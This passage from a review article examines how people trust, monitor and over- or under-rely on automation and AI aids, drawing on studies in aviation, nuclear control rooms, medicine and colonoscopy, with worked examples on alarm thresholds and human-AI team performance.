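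Patton's dissertation contains an earlier version of the review with the individual figures. The 25 correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average about 0.15, so trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in dependence. The highest correlation comes from a sample of only 6 people. The lowest comes from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, whose 18 participants used the controllers slightly less if they trusted them more, though a sample that small could easily produce such a result by chance.

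Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that changed the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased trust ratings about twice as fast as it increased dependence. This is compatible with the low correlation between trust and dependence across people, because an upgrade can raise everyone's trust and use even if the most trusting people are not the heaviest users. Average trust ratings can therefore help a manufacturer compare two versions of a program, but they will exaggerate the change in behaviour and be little help in predicting which operators will switch the program off.

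The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.15, because trust questionnaires differ widely and imprecise measurement lowers a correlation. Romeo and Conti report a dermatology study in which trust accounted for up to 24 per cent of the variation in reliance on AI advice. That is the upper end of one study's results, but it suggests that the link varies a good deal with the task.

Trust is more closely related to where people look. In the eye-tracking studies in Patton's review, the average correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to watch it less. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found this pattern only for trust based on the automation's performance, not for trust based on how it worked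 or why its designers built it. A correlation of −0.31 leaves about 90 per cent of the variation in looking unexplained, so eye tracking is not a reliable measure of trust either.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured general trust, trust in a particular system and actual use in the same 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. In each trial, they did the same four simulated tasks as in Vogl and colleagues' experiment and could use automation for any task. The automation was 70 per cent accurate in two trials and 90 per cent accurate in the other two.

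Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation (trait trust). After each trial, they filled in Jian's questionnaire about the system they had just used (state trust). The simulator recorded delegation, compliance and reliance. Delegation meant switching the automation on without a prompt, and compliance meant switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task dropped too low. Reliance was the total time the automation was on.

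Aviators with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust (p = 0.047), but neither predicted any of the three behaviours. Nor did the automation's accuracy have a significant effect on how much they used it. Delegation depended on the task:

| Task | Trials in which the aviator delegated it, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Balancing fuel between tanks | 59 |
| Keeping a moving circle on a target | 51 |
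| Retuning radios | 25 |
| Responding to warning lights | 24 |

Fuel and tracking need continuous attention, so handing them over probably saves more effort than handing over an occasional radio call. Compliance depended instead on workload, with an average rating of 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Delegation also kept the automation on for more total time than compliance did, which Ranes and colleagues take as a reason to leave operators in control of the switch.

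Each additional 10 percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with about one more point on the task score, but the aviators did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators were still monitoring the tasks they had handed over.

The study is weaker evidence of a gap between trust and behaviour than it appears from its p-values. In a sample of 17, a simple correlation across people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, roughly three times the average in Patton's review. The experiment was therefore likely to miss a correlation of average size. Five-minute trials may also have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, or, with four tasks to do, they may have found both good enough.

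### Workload, time and stakes

The busier operators are, the less choice they have about using automation, whatever they think of it. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which trust predicted dependence better under low than high workload. But the three workload experiments in Patton's review had conflicting results. In one, trust and compliance both rose with workload. In another, neither trust nor reliance changed. In the third, people trusted the automation less as their workload rose, yet also spent less time looking at it. Distrust would normally lead to more checking, but these people presumably had no attention to spare.

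Time pressure seems to work similarly. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people studied a problem, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final decision. People stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time for the final decision, and kept more to their own judgement when they had more time to study the problem beforehand. The effect was weaker in tasks such as spatial reasoning, where people resisted the suggestions even when hurried.

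In another experiment in the review, participants in a high-risk version of a task reported more trust in a warning system that was only 70 per cent reliable, particularly when they were busy. Higher stakes might be expected to make people more careful, but these participants may have wanted to believe in the system because they needed it.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Ignoring an alarm can be the correct decision, even though it looks like distrust. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, treats an alarm as a sensor reading that has crossed a threshold. Threats tend to produce higher readings than harmless events, but the readings overlap, so every threshold misses some threats or flags some harmless events. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (the share of threats that set off the alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events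 that do). Raising the hit rate without also raising the false-alarm rate requires a better sensor.

Suppose that 1 per cent of cases are threats, the hit rate is 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (about 16 per cent) are true. The alarm distinguishes threats from harmless cases well, but harmless cases are 99 times as common.

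Whether to act also depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *C*FA the cost of acting on a false alarm and *C*miss the cost of ignoring a real threat. As in Kaza and colleagues' radar task, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*FA on average and ignoring the alarm costs *p* × *C*miss. Acting is therefore better when

*p* > *C*FA ÷ (*C*FA + *C*miss)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. The 16 per cent chance that an alarm is true is well above this, so the operator should act. If a miss is only 4 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent, and the operator should ignore the alarm. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, acting on all 590 alarms would cause 495 units and ignoring them all would cause 95 × 4 = 380.

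This assumes that the operator has no other evidence. If a quick look at the radar would show whether the alarm is true, the operator can look before deciding whether to act. At a cost ratio of 4, ignoring an alarm costs on average 380 ÷ 590, or 0.64, times as much as a needless response, so a conclusive check is the best choice whenever it costs less than that. A better sensor that halved the false-alarm rate without losing any hits would make 28 per cent of alarms true, and acting would then be right at either cost ratio.

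People don't follow this rule closely. Patton describes probability matching, in which people follow automation about as often as it is right. With alarms that are true 16 per cent of the time, an operator who did this would respond to 16 per cent of them. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, responding at random at that rate would do as much harm over the 590 alarms as about 1,670 false alarms, compared with 495 for responding to them all.

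### Responding to alarms and to silence

An operator also has to decide what to do when there is no alarm. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving things unchecked while it is silent. This is a narrower sense of "reliance" than the usual one. He had suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), which reports an experiment in which people made less than the best use of both valid and invalid warnings.

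In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and leaving things unchecked should depend on how often silence means safety. In the example above, silence is wrong in only 5 of 9,410 cases. Even if a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, checking a silent case prevents, on average, only about 1 per cent of the harm a false alarm does. A sensible operator could therefore respond to every alarm and check almost nothing in between.

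Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, tested whether people keep reliance and compliance separate. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine numbers. A red cue meant that the digit was probably there and a green cue that it probably wasn't. For half the students, red cues were right 90 per cent of the time and green cues either 75 or 95 per cent. For the rest, green cues were right 90 per cent of the time and red cues either 75 or 95 per cent. The researchers compared each response with how readily the same students reported a 3 without cues.

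The accuracy of the red cues affected how students responded to the green ones. When a quarter of the red cues were false, students gave no weight to the green cues, although these were right 90 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the green cues made no significant difference to how students responded to red ones, but with only about 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

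The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so earlier researchers' suggestion that people notice false alarms more easily than missed threats cannot fully explain their behaviour. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something, even in an experiment where either mistake lost them 10 points. If operators in control rooms behave in the same way, false alarms do more harm than the formula accounts for, because they also lead people to check when nothing is wrong.

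### Automation bias and complacency

People show automation bias when they follow an automated recommendation, or miss something the automation didn't flag, without adequately weighing other evidence. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, and failing to act because the automation gave no warning is an error of omission. Complacency means checking the automation less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It concerns how people monitor a machine, while automation bias concerns what they decide.

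Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias through attention. An operator with several tasks looks less often at a machine that has worked well, because the other tasks need the time. The operator may fail to look at the underlying data, or look at them without taking them in. As long as the machine is right, this saves effort and does no harm, so the habit becomes stronger. When the machine makes a mistake, the operator misses the failure or accepts the wrong advice.

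In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers missed many of an automated system's failures when they monitored it while doing two manual tasks, but caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only job. Romeo and Conti cite a later review that found automation bias in single tasks too, and linked it to the mental effort of checking rather than the number of tasks. One difficult task, such as reading a complex radiology image, may therefore strain attention as much as several tasks at once.

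Attention may not explain everything, since people can also see contrary evidence and give it too little weight. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested an aid that had always been right until it gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who have stopped paying attention should struggle in both cases, so the extra harm seems to come from the advice itself.

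The experiments in Romeo and Conti's review involved 19,774 people, and healthcare was the most common setting. In two of the experiments, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the automated advice was wrong.

| Task | Doctors | Accuracy otherwise | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading heart traces | Cardiology fellows | 85% | 42% |
| Reading heart traces | Other physicians | 86% | 27% |
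| Reading mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Reading mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Reading mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced groups lost more than a third of their accuracy. In another study in the review, people with moderate knowledge of AI overrelied on it more often than people with very little knowledge or a great deal.

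These falls do not prove that the doctors were careless. Suppose a program is right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the program will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who always gave way would follow every one of the program's mistakes and still do better overall than by never giving way. Low accuracy on the program's mistakes is evidence of bias only if the doctor had good reason to overrule it in those cases. (How often the pair does better than either alone is a separate question.)

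Some of the studies found no general tendency to defer to machines. In one, participants making decisions about teachers' jobs were more inclined to end a contract on the basis of an algorithm's low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than if the name sounded Dutch. They used the advice to support a prejudice they already had, which is confirmation bias. The review is also little help in estimating how common automation bias is at work, because it selected studies designed to examine the subject, and experimenters often supply far more wrong advice than a working system would.

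### Is complacency just a label?

In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected that "complacency" does not explain why operators miss failures. An investigator learns that an operator missed a failure, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. Investigators don't use the word for an operator who checked just as rarely on a day when nothing broke. Since any missed failure would count as evidence of complacency, no observation could show that the explanation was wrong.

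Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had already proposed a way out in 2000: compare how often the operator checks with how often an ideal operator would. A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose that a check costs *c*, a failure happens on average once every *T* hours, and each hour of undetected failure costs *L*. Checking every *h* hours costs *c* ÷ *h* per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for *h* ÷ 2 hours on average, which adds *Lh* ÷ 2*T* per hour. The total is lowest when

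*h* = √(2*cT* ÷ *L*)

If a check takes 1 minute, a failure happens every 1,000 hours, and an hour of undetected failure does as much damage as 500 minutes of lost work, the best interval between checks is 2 hours. If the machine becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to 4 hours. So checking a more reliable machine less often is not necessarily complacent. If an operator checks the original machine every 2 hours and misses a failure that causes an accident within 20 minutes, the operator was unlucky rather than complacent. Checking every 10 hours would be complacent even if nothing ever went wrong.

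Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey applied the idea in 2008 with a simulated process plant. They knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis from an automated aid, and counted how many of them each participant looked at. Most of the 24 participants checked too little, and the people who later followed a wrong diagnosis were among those who had checked least. This answers the objection because the researchers could identify complacency before it had consequences.

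The objection still largely applies outside the laboratory. Accident investigators rarely have a record of how often somebody looked at a screen, and they have to estimate the failure rate and the costs after learning what happened, which makes it tempting to choose figures that put the operator at fault. The charge is fairly well supported for the Royal Majesty, if the NTSB was right that nobody deliberately cross-checked the receivers. With 1,509 people aboard, almost any plausible figures would justify at least one deliberate check in over thirty hours.

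### Reducing misplaced reliance

Designers often try to improve reliance by showing operators more about the automation, such as its confidence in each recommendation or the raw data behind it. Short gives the results of Sargent and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of such displays. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of a more transparent display | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
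|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

These displays greatly reduced errors in routine operation but were less than half as effective when the automation failed, which is when operators most need help. The figures combine several kinds of display, so confidence ratings alone may do better or worse. A confidence rating can help only if it is lower when the automation is wrong. Extra information can slow decisions, as in Akash and colleagues' experiment, and it can also mislead. In Romeo and Conti's review, coloured maps showing which parts of a mammogram influenced an AI system improved radiologists' accuracy when the system was right but led to over-diagnosis when it was wrong.

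Short's own experiments show that people can also rely on automation too little. She gave 208 people, and then another 163, snowfall forecasts that were 70 or 90 per cent reliable and asked them to decide whether to close a school. Participants trusted the forecasts highly but did not follow the more reliable ones as often as they should have. Showing participants the raw data tended to help more when the forecasts were less reliable.

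Another approach is to let operators experience failures during training. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, some participants met wrong diagnoses in training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those with direct experience checked significantly more of the necessary readings, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis later. The sample of 24 is too small to estimate the size of the benefit reliably. Apart from the extra training time, the main drawback is that people may become too sceptical. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which users who met a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who met its strengths first, but underestimated what it could do.

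Warnings take less effort to provide. In a staff-selection study covered by the same review, telling people about possible errors in an AI system made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking improved their decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect on how much they checked, although accountability to a superior may have a different effect.

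A designer can also make operators reach their own decision before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, along with two related designs in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, the three designs significantly reduced agreement with wrong advice compared with simply displaying an explanation or the system's uncertainty. When the advice was right, people did about equally well with either approach. But participants preferred the simpler displays and trusted them more, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced agreement with wrong advice. A company that chose its software by user satisfaction would therefore probably reject the more effective version.

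The evidence from medicine is less favourable. Romeo and Conti describe a study of diagnosis in which seeing the AI system's recommendation first improved doctors' overall accuracy but also made them more likely to follow wrong recommendations. Doctors who decided first sometimes stuck to their own judgement when they should have changed it. If the system agreed with them, they could also later trust it too much.

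Whether deciding first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose deciding first prevents 8 mistakes in every 100 cases where the program is wrong, but causes 1 in every 100 where the program is right. Over 1,000 cases, if the program is right 80 per cent of the time, deciding first prevents 16 mistakes and causes 8. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, it prevents 8 and causes 9, and every decision still takes longer.

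## How well operator and automation perform together

Joint performance is how well an operator and an automated system perform together, compared with how well each performs alone. Both comparisons are necessary because a doctor using a diagnostic program can do better than an unaided doctor but worse than the program alone.

Researchers usually measure accuracy, speed, safety and recovery. When threats are rare, they have to measure accuracy as misses and false alarms separately, because an operator who never reports anything would be right almost every time. Accidents are too rare to compare directly in most studies, so researchers count near misses or use an indirect measure, such as how often doctors find growths that could turn into cancer. Recovery is how quickly and how well the operator notices that the automation has failed and does the job without it.

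### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a company is choosing between two programs that each fail in 1 case out of 100. Program A recommends an action, while program B only organises the information.

| | Mistakes in 9,900 routine cases | Mistakes in 100 cases where the program fails | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with A | 99 (1%) | 60 (60%) | 159 |
| Operators with B | 297 (3%) | 20 (20%) | 317 |

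Operators make half as many mistakes overall with program A as with program B, but three times as many when the program fails. The two programs are about equally good if a mistake during a failure does as much harm as five routine mistakes, and B is better if it does more.

A buyer who sees only the average accuracy, 98.4 per cent for A and 96.8 per cent for B, cannot work this out or adjust the average for a site where the programs fail more often. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, operators would make fewer mistakes with B even if every mistake did the same harm. Researchers therefore need to report routine performance and performance at failure separately.

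### When either one can catch a threat

In some jobs a detection by either the operator or the automation is enough. A threat then gets through only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = automation's miss rate × operator's miss rate on the threats the automation missed

Suppose the automation misses 5 per cent of threats and the operator misses 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 threats, the automation misses 50. If the operator's misses are independent of the automation's, the operator also misses 20 per cent of those 50, so 10 threats get through, or 1 per cent.

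But the operator may miss a much larger share of the threats that the automation misses. Fog can hide a small boat from both a camera and a person, and an operator may stop looking while the alarm is silent. If the operator misses 80 per cent of the 50 threats that the automation missed, 40 get through, or 4 per cent of all threats. The operator then catches only a fifth of the automation's misses instead of four-fifths.

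The operator's overall miss rate could be 20 per cent in both cases. In the second, the operator would miss 40 of the automation's 50 misses and 160 of the other 950 threats. Testing the operator and the automation separately would not reveal this difference. A tester could switch off the alarm for some known threats in a simulator and count how many the operator catches. This would show whether operators stop looking, but would underestimate the joint miss rate if the threats that real automation misses are also unusually hard for people to see.

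Accepting a detection from either the operator or the automation also increases false alarms. If each independently raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless cases, at least one of them will do so in almost 10 per cent. Requiring both to agree would cut that to 0.25 per cent, but would miss 24 per cent of threats if their misses are also independent.

### Better routines, worse failures

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They rated automation as higher in degree if it did more within a stage of the decision or took over a later stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and averaged the rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

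| | All experiments with data | Experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation generally improved results while it worked and made them worse when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The proposed explanation for the worse results during failures is that people have to keep up with the situation when they still choose the action, but not when they only receive recommendations. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation consistent with this explanation. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but they controlled weapon release than they did under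 full automation.

The evidence for a sharp change at the choosing stage is weaker than −0.90 suggests. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments in that column measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin research group. Across all the experiments, nine measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found that more automation made it worse. Rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how much worse operators would do.

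### The dispute over control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, who may behave differently from professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The crews used computerised procedures to test a pressure-relief system, running the procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. In the failure scenarios, a valve did not close.

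Crews with more automation handled the stuck valve no worse, and they scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange with David Kaber, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and are essentially unpredictable, so experiments on simple tasks are a poor guide to them.

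In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that Jamieson and Skraaning had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve broke while the computerised procedures kept working. They argued that a system that helps crews manage faults should help them more when it does more. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. The study had only eight crews in each condition, too few to rule out a real effect, and did not measure routine performance. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

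The first objection is the strongest. The experiment is useful to a plant owner worried about stuck valves, but it doesn't test what happens when the procedure software skips a step or recommends the wrong one. But the reply contains no new evidence that experts suffer from the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex work is still an open question. Running the same simulation with faulty software would be a fairer test. In 2024 the two sides were still arguing, partly over what counts as an automation failure.

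### How reliable does an aid need to be?

Designers often cite 70 per cent, a figure from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, as the reliability below which an aid is supposed to do more harm than good. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure and repeats their analysis for the FAA.

Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference, though a few comparisons scored 2 or −2. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero where the aid was right 70 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 77 per cent).

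Rein and colleagues used effect sizes instead, so that a large benefit counted for more than a small one. Their line, from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, was

effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at about 65 per cent. The two estimates are close, but the second has a confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability also explained only 24 per cent of the variation in how much an aid helped. Among aids that were right 60 to 67 per cent of the time, the effects ranged from −2.37 in a flight simulation to +3.23 in a visual search task.

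Only 2 of the 12 studies had any negative effects. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, in which people flew a simulated aircraft or drone and the aid helped with a secondary task. Without those two studies, the line would not cross zero within the range of the data. The threshold therefore depends largely on results from people multitasking in one kind of flight simulation.

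Overall reliability is also a poor measure of an alarm for rare events. The alarm in the earlier example was right in 95 per cent of cases, but with only 1 threat in 100 cases, a broken alarm that never sounds would be right in 99 per cent. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the FAA's conflict predictor. Its score was above the whole confidence interval if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, and below the interval if they counted none of those pairs.

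A single threshold also doesn't account for the operator's own accuracy, though an aid that helps a weak operator could be of little use to a strong one.

### Losing track of the situation

Operators who have to take over from failed automation need to know what is going on. The best-known way to measure this is the psychologist Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions, then checks the answers against the simulator's records. An operator supervising several ships might get questions such as:

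- How fast is the second ship going? (perception)
- Which ship has drifted off its planned route? (understanding)
- Which two ships will come closest in the next ten minutes? (projection)

The method measures what operators know when the simulation freezes, rather than how aware they feel. But the freeze interrupts the work, and after the first round of questions people may start memorising what they expect to be asked. The method is also impractical on a real ship. The correct answers must come from the simulated world rather than the operator's display, because the display can be wrong. The GPS position shown on the Royal Majesty was 17 miles off, so the second officer could have reported it perfectly without knowing where the ship was.

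Eleven experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis measured situation awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five, did not change in four and rose in two, and the average correlation between automation and awareness was −0.29. Where experiments had no direct measure, the meta-analysis counted errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. That makes it harder to explain the same kinds of error by poor awareness.

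Taking over involves noticing the failure, working out the current state, choosing a response and carrying it out. Someone who has been doing something else has more to work out. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers who do other tasks while the car drives have poorer situation awareness than people driving manually. This happens with both adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and highly automated driving, which gives people more opportunity to look away. At 110 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the road travels about 150 metres before acting.

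According to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, earlier studies produced mixed findings on whether drivers look away from the road more during partially automated driving, with some reporting a marked increase.

Endsley and Kiris suggested in 1995 that a medium level of automation would be the best compromise because it keeps the operator involved. Onnasch and her colleagues found no safe level. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk when the automation failed, so they recommend leaving people some of the decisions and actions if manual takeover is a serious concern.

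### When a person and an AI system beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the effects as Hedges' *g*, and a positive number means the pair did better.

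| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
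| The same, in tasks such as writing or making images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI systems usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. For creative tasks, the difference between the pair and the better of the two is based on only 34 effects and could be zero, although it is significantly more favorable to the pair than the difference for choices between fixed options.

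One research team used the same design and equally accurate AI for two of its tasks, which makes the pattern easier to see:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This judgement mattered a great deal because the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied. If the person and the AI erred independently, at least one would be right about 95 per cent of the time when classifying birds and 88 per cent when judging reviews, and people who always knew which to believe would reach those figures. People classifying birds came close, but people judging reviews would have done better to always accept the AI's answer.

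*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also reports that people made poor use of a good aid. Participants looked for a signal with an aid that gave both a judgment and a degree of certainty. The aid's sensitivity, *d*′ = 3, corresponds to being right about 93 per cent of the time if misses and false alarms are equally common. Even so, participants using the aid performed almost as badly as the least efficient statistical models of combining two opinions, and used the information less efficiently than two people working together. The main reason seems to be that they gave the aid too little weight.

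In the meta-analysis, explanations and confidence ratings did not significantly affect the pair's performance. This is surprising given the large benefits of transparent displays in Sargent and colleagues' review, but Vaccaro and colleagues were comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways. They think it would be more useful to divide the task and give the AI only the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average effect of +0.22 was not statistically significant.

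The average of −0.23 may be slightly too low. If the person and the AI are about equally good, chance will make one of them look better in any experiment, and the pair is then compared with that inflated score. The results also varied widely, and most came from researchers' own test platforms rather than workplaces.

The experiments predate mid-2023, so they mostly involve weaker AI systems than those in use now. If the pattern still holds, better AI will make the pair do worse than the AI alone more often, because the AI will outperform the person in more tasks. For employers that have to keep a person in charge for legal, ethical or safety reasons, comparing the pair with the person alone is more relevant.

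### Detection aids in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is one of the few areas where researchers have compared doctors with and without AI on tens of thousands of real patients. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and the AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

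Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI software and 36.7 per cent without it. In 22 trials of advanced growths, which are more dangerous, the rates were 12.7 and 11.5 per cent, so most of the extra detections were probably of less dangerous growths. A three-month trial at Zhou's institution found no significant difference (40.1 per cent with the software and 41.8 per cent without), and the unit stopped using the software.

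Cancer rates matter more than detection rates, but the evidence on them is weaker. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports an analysis of US health records in which interval cancers, those that appear between colonoscopies, occurred at nearly half the rate of earlier practice. The analysts matched more than 1.5 million patients from 2015–2019 with the same number from 2022–2025, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*.

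Because this compares two periods, other improvements between them, such as better cameras or stricter quality targets, could explain the difference. Patients in the later group have also had less time to develop cancer, which would exaggerate the benefit unless the analysts followed both groups for the same length of time. In a 2025 guideline that Zhou describes, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence on long-term outcomes was so uncertain.

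### Working without the aid again

Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect among 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software.

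| | Before AI | After, software off | After, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on, which may help explain the fall.

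If the decline is real, it could also affect the trials in which the software looked useful. In the later period, the software seems to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but both rates are below the original 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have lowered the unassisted results in other trials too. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had already used AI.

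The software usually increases detection, so a rate below the starting level with the software on could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common after 60. But more of them were men, who have adenomas more often.

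The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 and over, so it could not remove all of the difference. Zhou also points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends looking while pulling the camera back. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have hurried. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

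Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at one centre where half of the examination rooms had the software. They reported no evidence of deskilling. They followed doctors for longer than the Polish study did, but at only one centre and without assigning patients at random.

The Polish result is a reason to test for skill loss, not proof of it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, said in Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect and that there was no established way to prevent it. The Polish doctors already did almost half of their examinations without the software, so regular practice without it may not be enough.

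## Organisations, teams and culture

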